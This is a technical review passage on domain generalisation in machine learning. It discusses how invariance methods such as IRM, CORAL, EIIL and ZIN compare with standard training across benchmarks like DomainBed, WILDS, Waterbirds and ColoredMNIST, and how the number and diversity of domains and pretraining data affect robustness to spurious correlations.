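One experiment tested the effect of more domains by training on sets of digits that differed in rotation and in how well colour predicted the label. The total number of training images stayed fixed. In the target domain the digits were upright and colour was random, so guessing would score about 50% and perfect digit recognition would score 75%.

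| Source domains | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, penalty weight 1 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 68.5% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 69.4% |
| CORAL, penalty weight 500 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 59.8% |
| MESSI | 50.8% | 57.1% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 73.5% |

With three domains, every method performed at chance, and most of the improvement came by nine domains. After that, accuracy fell slightly with a weak penalty and by several points with a strong one, as one would expect if matching more domains removes useful features. This evidence is limited because each domain supplied less than a fifth as many images with seventeen domains as with three, and there is no ERM curve to show how much of the decline would occur without any penalty. In addition, CORAL matches the overall distribution, while the theorem concerns the distribution within each class.

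A comparison on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, isolates the effect of the matching penalty better because the architecture stays the same. A mixture of experts without any matching scored 89.1% on unseen styles. Matching all the domains lowered this to 87.1%, even though there were only three source domains, and matching randomly chosen pairs gave 87.0%. MESSI scored 90.9%.

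On iWildCam, with 243 source cameras, MESSI had a macro F1 score of 33.2 at new locations, compared with 28.0 for the better of two other mixtures of experts. It also scored about 4 points higher at familiar locations, so better recognition of animals in general may explain much of its advantage.

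## What experiments with more domains have found

If comparing domains helps a learner reject spurious features, invariance methods should beat ERM on datasets with several domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this on a large scale in 2020 with DomainBed, a shared set of datasets and code, and found hardly any difference between the two.

### DomainBed

Researchers had previously tested each new method with their own networks, data splits and settings, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and eight other methods, including IRM, DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD, under the same conditions on seven image datasets. They held out one domain of a dataset as the target, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every domain. They tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They ran the whole study three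 times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

Well-tuned ERM did better than any previously published method. It scored 85.7% on PACS, against 84.5% for the best earlier result, and 67.5% on Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects in four styles), against 65.5%. The researchers suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation, meaning random crops, flips and colour changes. No method's average over the seven datasets beat ERM's by more than one percentage point, and some methods did worse. On DomainNet, the largest dataset, IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%.

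The datasets may partly explain this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all of them except ColoredMNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label a given image should have. For example, a dog is labelled "dog" whether it is drawn or photographed. This is close to covariate shift, the case in which Ahuja and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM.

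The datasets also have few domains. ColoredMNIST has three, Rotated MNIST and DomainNet have six each, and the other four have four each. With one domain held out, the learner has two to five source domains.

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from practical applications, covers a much wider range of domain counts. By Wang and colleagues' count, it runs from five hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, to 323 camera traps in iWildCam, 2,586 domains in a set of Amazon reviews and 120,084 in a chemistry dataset. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) notes that IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training in the original WILDS experiments. This suggests that a shortage of domains is not the main obstacle, since even thousands of domains do not help IRM if they are not diverse.

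### Choosing a model without target data

Every method has settings that someone must choose, and the usual way to choose them is to compare accuracy on held-out data like the data the model will meet. In domain generalisation no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compared three rules:

- Source validation holds back a fifth of the images from each source domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them.
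- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with the same settings several times, each time without one of the source domains, and picks the settings that do best on the missing domains.
- Oracle validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on data from the target domain. A real developer can't do this, so it serves only to show what a better rule might achieve.

| | All datasets, ERM | All datasets, best other method | ColoredMNIST, ERM | ColoredMNIST, IRM |
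|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

For ERM, changing the rule makes more difference than changing the method.

Each ColoredMNIST score is an average over three target domains, only one of which is hard. When the reversed domain is the target, ERM, which minimises the pooled loss, predicts from colour and scores about 10%. When the reversed domain is one of the two sources, colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time in the pooled data, so ERM gains little from using colour and should score close to 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, almost exactly what ERM scored under source validation.

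With oracle validation, IRM averaged 70.2%. If it scored about 75% on the two easy targets, it must have scored about 60% on the reversed one. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' statement that no method beat random guessing on that target under any of the three rules. IRM's training evidently produced some networks that mostly ignored colour. Source validation did not select them, because networks that use colour are more accurate in the source domains. An invariance method is designed to give up accuracy on the source domains, so selecting networks by that accuracy works against it.

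Leaving one domain out fits the aim better because it tests each setting on a domain the network has not seen, but it also removes a domain from training. ColoredMNIST has only two source domains, so each trial network trains on one, and IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

WILDS sets aside separate domains for validation. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested how well this works on Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, one for validation and one for testing. They found practically no correlation between a network's accuracy at the validation hospital and at the test hospital. On a coloured-digit dataset, the correlation was 0.98 for one method and 0.31 for DANN. Such erratic results are not surprising, because one validation domain provides only a single observation of how domains differ.

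Information about the target can also leak into published comparisons, even when researchers follow a proper rule, because they may have used earlier target results to decide which range of training settings to search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing each trained network on several target domains at once, since it is harder to tune for all of them. On three targets from NICO++, a dataset of photographs grouped by setting, oracle validation raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when they chose a network for each target separately, and by 0.72 points when they chose one network for all three. Both gains are as large as many of the differences between methods in DomainBed.

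### From 4 to 192 domains

Wang and colleagues, who proved a lower bound on the number of source domains, also tested the effect of that number directly. Artificial datasets suit this purpose because a researcher can generate any number of domains. For each ColoredMNIST domain, they drew the rate at which colour disagrees with the label at random between 0 and 1. They trained nine of DomainBed's methods on up to 192 such domains, with default settings, and tested them on a target where colour and label disagree half the time. These are three of the methods, with source validation:

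| Source domains | 4 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 48 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| CORAL | 65.9% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| IRM | 55.0% | 59.1% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

All three methods approach 75% accuracy, the most a classifier can reach using shape alone. ERM makes more than half of its gain between four and six domains. IRM gains the most but is less accurate than ERM at every number of domains.

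Wang and colleagues see the rise as support for their theorem, but there is a simpler explanation. Colour predicts the label in some of their domains and the opposite label in others, and these biases cancel in the pooled data as the number of domains grows. Colour predicts the label better than shape does only if the average disagreement rate is below 25% or above 75%. This happens in one in twelve draws with four random domains, and in about one in 200 with ten. ERM therefore stops relying on colour without comparing any domains. The target domain is also a lenient test, because colour carries no information there and a network that follows it scores 50%, rather than the 10% it would score if the colours were reversed.

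By this calculation, an ideal ERM learner would average about 73% with four domains, and the real networks scored 67%. The amount of data may account for some of the difference. Each domain had 7,000 images, so the networks had 28,000 training images with four domains and over 1.3 million with 192. MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so each must have appeared about 19 times in the largest training set, in varying colours. The researchers also varied the number of images per domain. Accuracy still rose with the number of domains when each domain had at least 2,000 images, but fluctuated when each had 1,000. However, they did not hold the total number of images fixed.

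The result would apply to real domains only if their biases cancelled in the same way. If cows stand on grass in most countries, adding countries brings the pooled data closer to that typical bias rather than to zero. If the disagreement rates had been drawn between 0 and 30%, colour in a single source domain would predict the label better than shape five times out of six. With many domains, the average rate would approach 15%, and ERM would rely on colour almost every time.

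The paper's other dataset, Rotated MNIST, has a similar weakness. The target digits are rotated by 45 degrees, and those in each source domain by a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The nearest source angle is on average 9 degrees from the target with four source domains but about 0.2 degrees with 192, so the target is then hardly a new domain.

The content of a new domain can matter more than the number of domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports two experiments that each add a third source domain to the standard ColoredMNIST domains. The methods still failed on the target domain, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain. Lowering that agreement to 20% brought their accuracy on the target close to their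 accuracy elsewhere.

Even this contrast can be explained without invariance. With equal amounts of data, the average agreement is 80% in the first case, above the 75% that shape achieves, and 63% in the second, below it. The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues' diversity experiments. To show that a learner benefits from comparing domains, a researcher has to keep the pooled correlation fixed while changing the domains.

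### Whether the benchmarks include harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM still often has the highest accuracy on unseen domains across many popular benchmarks. They argue that this is because the benchmarks are flawed.

Salaudeen and colleagues base their argument on a pattern called accuracy on the line. Across many trained models, those with higher accuracy on the source distribution usually have higher accuracy on the target too. Harmful spurious correlations should produce the opposite pattern, as on ColoredMNIST, where following colour instead of shape raises source accuracy but lowers target accuracy. They conclude that if a benchmark shows accuracy on the line, its target domains don't include a shift that makes relying on spurious correlations reduce accuracy. Removing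 those correlations won't improve target accuracy on such a benchmark, and may discard some useful information.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in widely used benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy on some groups of examples. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the target data. The paper identified them with OODSelect, a method that searches the target data for examples where the usual pattern breaks down. The finding is evidence against concluding from overall benchmark results that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice and that developers can safely use ERM, even though many of the benchmarks contain real photographs from real places.

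An average can hide this. Suppose that relying more on the background raises accuracy by 5 points on 70% of the target images and lowers it by 5 points on the other 30%. Overall accuracy rises by 2 points, so relying on the shortcut improves the benchmark score. A search for groups with a particular pattern will always find some by chance, so their existence proves little. The evidence is better if the groups are large or if the examples in a group have something recognisable in common.

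Methods rank differently on datasets with a deliberate shortcut, but not every invariance method ranks well. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and ColoredMNIST in a domain adaptation setting, with very few unlabelled target examples available. Most existing methods did poorly on the target, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the poor results of DANN and similar methods to the fact that they match overall distributions. Its own method, which trains for a range of plausible target distributions, improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only by 6.6% on ColoredMNIST.

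### Text shortcuts that reverse

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text in which the shortcut reverses in the target domain. Their three datasets were book reviews that readers had marked as helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plot summaries of thrillers and romances. They created a shortcut in each dataset in three ways.

1. They inserted a word that depended on the label.
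2. They inserted a word that depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the label.
3. They selected examples so that an existing feature of the text went with the label.

There were only two source domains. For the label-dependent word, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one domain, 90% in the other, and never in the target domain.

IRM beat ERM on the target domain in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On the book reviews with the label-dependent word, ERM scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. However, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM on new examples from the source domains.

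Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average agreement at 85% for the label-dependent word and the selected examples, and varied only the gap between the two domains. With no gap, the domains are identical, so IRM cannot identify the shortcut. A small gap was often enough for IRM to begin to reject it, and accuracy on the target tended to rise as the gap widened. Because the pooled correlation stayed the same, these results are much better evidence for the value of diversity than the ColoredMNIST experiments.

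The conditions suited IRM in several ways. An inserted word is a simple shortcut that probably has few dimensions, so the linear theory would not require many domains. The researchers also froze the language model, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 features. This classifier can't memorise the labels of 80,000 book reviews, many of which were deliberately mislabelled, so training errors remain. The IRMv1 penalty depends on these errors to detect differences between domains. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that IRM may behave differently when the whole network is trainable.

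They next tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They paired a typically male profession with a typically female one and resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other and never in the target. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the target was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. IRM's advantage was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, than for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. When two professions are hard to tell apart by their descriptions, a model is more likely to rely on gender.

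The gain was much less clear when the shortcut was rare. The researchers added an actor's name to 5% of a set of film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. They tested each model on reviews with no added name, a helpful name or a misleading one.

| | No added name | Helpful name | Misleading name | Overall target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
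| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

IRM made the predictions far less dependent on the name but lowered overall accuracy. With a penalty weight of 10, its overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly above ERM's, but the names had more influence. A benchmark that reported only overall accuracy would rank ERM above the model that depends least on the name. A developer without target data would have trouble choosing between the two penalty weights.

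In all these experiments, the researchers built the source domains so that the shortcut would vary between them. It may not vary between domains that arise naturally. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM gave little benefit when the domains were genres of text, and it did better when the researchers constructed domains with different rates of a known bias.

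### Where the errors arise

A low score on a new domain doesn't show what went wrong. Galstyan and colleagues therefore measure four errors for each trained network:

1. $e'_0$ is the network's error on the source domains.
2. $e'_1$ is the lowest error on the target that any linear classifier could achieve with the network's representation, even one trained on target labels.
3. $e'_2$ is the error on the target of the best single classifier for source and target data together.
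4. $e'_3$ is the network's actual error on the target.

The actual error is then the sum

$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1 - e'_0) + (e'_2 - e'_1) + (e'_3 - e'_2).$$

Suppose the four errors are 2%, 5%, 8% and 30%. The representation contains nearly all the information needed for the target, since a classifier trained on target labels would have an error of only 5%. A single classifier for all the domains could also achieve 8% error on the target. The remaining 22 points come from training on the source domains, which did not find that classifier. More varied source domains might fix this. If $e'_1$ were 30%, a better classifier would not help, because the representation would lack the necessary information.

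Galstyan and colleagues found different failures on two datasets. One was a version of ColoredMNIST with five domains, each with its own colour for each digit. Every method, including ERM, learned a representation that was invariant only across the training domains. A linear classifier could not distinguish those domains from one another in the representation, but the unseen domain was still easy to recognise. Error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%, although its digits were still separable in the representation. With the right penalty weight, a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the domain had 9% error on both the unseen domain and the source domains.

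On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in images of lymph node tissue, invariance extended to the new hospitals but didn't help. For the networks that did best, the largest part of the error came from the representation, which separated tumours from healthy tissue less well at the new hospitals. Accuracy didn't correlate with how well a representation hid which hospital an image came from. In ordinary training, the representation even tended to get worse for the test hospital as it became more invariant. The researchers say they don't know whether one causes the other.

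They then replaced the representation with one from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without its labels. They froze this representation and trained only the classifier. ERM's error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% without a penalty on large weights. IRM's error with the same frozen features was 8.1%. With the same three source hospitals throughout, the better representation made far more difference than the choice between ERM and IRM. The original network had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that freezing caused the improvement.

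### Domains in the pretraining data

Most image experiments now start from a pretrained network, which makes it hard to count the domains the network has been trained on. In DomainBed's experiments on PACS, each target has three source domains, but the networks had already been trained on over a million labelled ImageNet photographs. When the target domain is photographs, the network has therefore already been trained on images in that style.

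Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing training the whole network on the source domains with training only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained representation unchanged.

| Target domain | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
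| Office-Home, average of four | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Within PACS, training the whole network on the three source domains added nothing when the target was photographs but 31 points when it was sketches, and the benefit grew steadily as the target became less like ImageNet. On Office-Home, training the whole network lowered the average. On targets where this training doesn't help, a method could therefore rank highly by preserving the pretrained features, without learning anything from differences between the source domains.

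Yu and colleagues recommend networks pretrained without labels. With one such network, training only the last layer gave 43.4% accuracy on Office-Home and training the whole network gave 57.3%, so training on the source domains mattered again. Pretraining without labels reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The network was still trained on the ImageNet photographs, and its last-layer accuracy may be lower only because its features are less clearly grouped by category.

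Much larger training sets raise the same issue. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen writes that researchers in the field tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in deployment. The main evidence for this view came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 to match images from the web with their captions. CLIP recognised objects in sketches, paintings and cartoons far better than models trained on ImageNet, but it was unclear whether it had learned to generalise to these styles or had seen them in training.

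CLIP might have done well on test sets because its training data contained the test images or close copies of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing the training images most similar to the test sets and retraining. The retrained models did almost as well as the originals, so near-copies were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

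Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that the dataset still contained at least 12 million drawings, paintings and other renditions after near-copies were removed. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used the labels to train classifiers to sort a collection of about 200 million. They set the classifiers strictly enough that 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural, which left 57 million images with hardly any renditions. CLIP models trained on these images did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came from having seen those styles in training.

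The 57 million photographs must have spanned many places, cameras and lighting conditions. By most counts, they cover more domains than any dataset in DomainBed or WILDS. But they hardly varied in the way that matters for recognising a sketch.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effects of diversity and overlap with a controlled experiment. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen styles from DomainNet, which has clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They kept the size of the training set roughly constant. The test was always to recognise the same classes of object in the target style, with all of DomainNet's classes as possible answers. For sketches, the results were:

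| Training data in addition to photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

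Including four other styles in training raised accuracy by almost 11 points over photographs alone, although the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. This is domain generalisation, and a larger number of images can't explain it. But the model that had seen sketches of the tested classes scored another 14 points higher, so diversity closed less than half of the gap between the photographs-only model and this one.

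When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some greatly improved accuracy, while others improved it little or slightly reduced it. Training on sketches of some DomainNet classes even made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the other classes. The researchers suspected that, because every sketch in training belonged to a limited set of classes, the model had learned to associate sketches with those classes. To test this, they replaced the sketches with ones of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. Adding a domain can thus create a spurious correlation if the new domain contains only some of the classes.

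Training on diverse styles did not enable the model to recognise doodles of classes it had seen only in other styles. When trained on every style, but with doodles of only some classes, it recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes and 1.7% from the others. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles with internal features that it shared less with the other styles. What it had learned about dogs from photographs and paintings therefore did not carry over to doodles of dogs.

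*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a similar experiment on newer models that answer questions about images, but varies kinds of spurious correlation rather than styles. The researchers fine-tuned two models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on examples of many kinds and tested them on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on those unseen kinds rose with the number of kinds in training, but accuracy on ordinary images without a spurious correlation fell. The researchers suspect that the models had learned a new shortcut. Because spurious examples replaced ordinary ones in the training data, their share of the data rose along with the number of kinds, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two produced the gain.

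## Ways to make up for missing domains

A developer who can't collect more domains can use other knowledge instead. Subspace recovery relies on the assumption that invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every domain. Web-scale pretraining relies on the hope that the pretraining data already covers the target's conditions. Other methods rely on a guess about which feature is spurious, a way to alter that feature, a few examples in which the correlation fails, or a statistical model of how domains differ. If the knowledge is wrong, the result can be worse than ordinary training.

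### Inferring domains from pooled data

Many datasets mix several conditions without recording which example came from which. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) try to reconstruct useful domains from such data with a method called EIIL.

1. Train an ordinary network on the pooled data and freeze it. This is the reference model.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two domains.
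3. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
4. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance method, using the inferred domains.

The third step looks for the split that makes the reference model look least invariant. Suppose the reference model on ColoredMNIST uses only colour and is 85% confident in every prediction. Slightly more confidence would lower the loss on each digit whose colour agrees with its label and raise it on the others. These effects cancel in the pooled data, so the penalty is zero. The search makes the penalty large by putting the agreeing digits in one domain and the disagreeing ones in the other. Colour then always agrees with the label in the first domain and never in the second, compared with 90% and 80% of the time in the original domains. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both new domains.

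IRM scored 68.4% on the target with the inferred domains and 65.5% with the original ones, a difference within the margin of error. ERM scored 13.8%. On Waterbirds, inferred domains raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, and a method that knew the true groups reached 84.6%. The reference model worked better when its training stopped early. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn the background first.

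EIIL depends on a reference model that has learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in ColoredMNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original domains. With less than 10% flipped, ERM learned shape and did well by itself, while EIIL failed because it treated shape as the feature to remove. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was programmed to use only colour, but writing such a model requires knowing that colour is spurious.

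Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid this kind of dependence. Their example has two accounts of how the same data arose, each with two equally common domains:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% in both domains | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both domains |
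| Invariant feature | shape | colour |

In both accounts, shape and colour are both right for 63.75% of the pooled examples, only shape for 11.25%, only colour for 21.25%, and neither for 3.75%. The pooled distributions are identical, so even unlimited pooled data can't show which account is true. Lin and colleagues prove that every pooled distribution of this general type has an alternative explanation with different invariant features. A learner needs either domain labels or an assumption from outside the data.

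They also built both datasets and reversed the spurious feature in the target domain:

| | Uses domain labels | Target accuracy, shape invariant | Target accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that whatever ERM relies on most is spurious, which explains both its success on the first dataset and its failure on the second. Because networks are biased towards simple features, this is a reasonable guess for grass behind cows, but a poor one when the easiest feature to learn is also the right one.

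Newer methods make similar assumptions. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, repeatedly sort training images into "easy" and "hard" according to whether the current model classifies them correctly, and give each group its own part of the classifier. They calculate when the errors point to the examples that break the correlation. If the background agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the data, and the model's prediction follows the background except with probability $\epsilon$, the share of such examples among the errors is

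$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, images whose background conflicts with their label make up 72% of the hard group, although they are only 5% of the data. If the model follows the background only 80% of the time, their share of the hard group falls to 17%. In the experiments, the hard group contained 82% of the land birds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. In a set of skin images where a patch beside the lesion is the shortcut, it contained only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch.

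Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, replaces the guess with extra information about each example, such as the time or place of recording. ZIN also looks for the split with the largest invariance penalty, but the split may depend only on this information. The information has to meet two conditions. First, it must not help predict the label once the invariant features are known. Otherwise the search could put all the cows in one domain and all the camels in the other, and then not even the animal's body would have a stable relation to the label. Second, for every spurious feature, some split based on the information must make that feature's relation to the label differ between domains.

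In one test, models trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 had to predict the relative prices of newer ones. Given the year of construction as the extra information, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with one domain per decade. In another test, models had to recognise smiling in CelebA portraits, where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test domain was 47.6% for ERM. ZIN did no better with one annotation of each face, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with domains based on gender itself. The number of domains that ZIN inferred made little difference, so the gain came from more informative annotations. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which may partly be an effect of smiling and would then violate the first condition.

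Violating the condition lowered accuracy when models trained on satellite data from other continents had to identify land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the extra information, 62.5% with climate, and 58.3% with ERM. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse than location because climate itself helps to predict what grows in a place.

Splitting the data also can't create variation that the data lack. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) extends both IRM and ZIN by letting the model learn the penalty's strength. It names insufficiently diverse training domains as one reason earlier versions can't guarantee success on new domains.

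### Generating domains

If a developer knows which feature is spurious and can change it without changing the label, they can generate the missing variation by computer. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) have the developer supply a family of transformations, such as colouring digits so that colour disagrees with the label at any chosen rate. Their method then learns how often to use each setting while it trains the model.

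On ColoredMNIST, the adaptive version of IRM scored 72.3% on the target, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the usual domains and 72.2% for IRM with two hand-picked disagreement rates of 20% and 80%. The improvement over the usual domains may not come from invariance. The learned disagreement rates averaged about 35%, so colour agreed with the label only about 65% of the time in the generated data, less often than shape did. With the hand-picked rates, colour carried no information about the label in the pooled data. When the researchers removed parts of the method, the average rate fell to between 20% and 31%, and accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 69.5%. Measuring what the IRM penalty adds would require training ERM on the same generated digits.

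On rotated digits, the adaptive method raised accuracy at the worst angle to 94.2%, from 65.8% with standard IRM. But standard IRM trained on only two angles, while the adaptive method learned to use all five, including the three that standard IRM had not seen in training. The designer's list of rotations already included the target domains.

Image generators can now change features that simple transformations can't. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses these generators to repaint the background of each training photograph.

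1. A detector finds the labelled object, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. A diffusion model fills in everything outside the outline according to a text prompt such as "lake" or "forest", producing four versions of each image.
3. The network learns to give similar representations to versions of the same object and different ones to different objects.
4. The researchers then train the network to classify, with extra weight on the groups where it does worst.

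Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. On MetaShift, another set of photographs with misleading contexts, it was 81.7%, compared with 61.3%. Without the third step, the Waterbirds score fell to 89.6%, so the benefit of the matched versions did not come only from adding images. Such pairs are more informative than ordinary domains because two versions of one photograph differ only in what the generator changed, while photographs from two countries differ in their cows as well as their landscapes.

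This precision also limits the method, because a network can still rely on any spurious feature inside the outline. In Leng and colleagues' example of white indoor cats and tan lions, body colour would remain just as reliable a shortcut after the backgrounds were repainted. Randomising can also remove useful information. In the app for birdwatchers, a lake is real evidence of a water bird, but a model trained on random backgrounds would have learned to ignore it.

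### Using examples that break the correlation

Some datasets contain a few examples in which the spurious correlation fails. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land. These images have little influence on the average loss, but a developer who has labelled the backgrounds can give them more weight.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, divides the data into groups by label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four, one for each combination of bird and background. The method minimises the loss of the worst group,

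$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, each group has a weight $q_g$. After every training step, the learner multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta R_g}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If $\eta = 0.01$ and one group has a loss of 2 while another has a loss of 0.1, the first group's weight grows nearly sevenfold relative to the second's in a hundred steps. This is the same principle as min-max training over domains, but the groups contain more knowledge, because someone has already identified the background as the problem.

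Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting or DFR, uses the labels later. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. In this set the background no longer predicts the label, so even an ordinary loss gives the classifier no reason to use it. Yadav and colleagues report these results for Waterbirds:

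| | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set only | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | training and validation | 92.5% | 95.4% |

The last three worst-group scores are too close to rank. Scores differ more between papers. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 84.6% in Creager and colleagues' experiments, 86.0% in Matymov and colleagues' comparison and 90.7% in Garg and colleagues'.

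Last-layer retraining changes only the weights that the classifier gives to existing features, yet it removes nearly three quarters of the errors in the worst group. The ERM representation must therefore already contain enough information about the birds, and the reliance on the shortcut must come mostly from how the last layer weights the features. Galstyan and colleagues' coloured digits were a similar case. If this holds generally, a developer with few domains mainly needs help choosing among features, which takes far less data than learning them.

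Retraining only the last layer doesn't work well everywhere. The network in Yadav and colleagues' experiments was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, so it may have had good bird features before it saw Waterbirds. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues used networks without pretraining, and the representation was the weak point. A new last layer can't restore information that the representation lacks. On MetaShift, last-layer retraining reached only 72.8%, about 9 points below the method with generated backgrounds, which retrains the whole network.

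Both methods also need group labels, at least for some examples. When people can't label the groups by hand, an automated tool can look for them by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested both methods under conditions closer to medical practice, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. They found that the automated tool struggled with complex features and very small groups.

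They also found that validation sets with too few minority examples were unreliable for choosing a model or its settings. With ten such examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods. The most consistent method in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't need group labels. It generates slightly altered images that change the model's decision and adds them to the training data.

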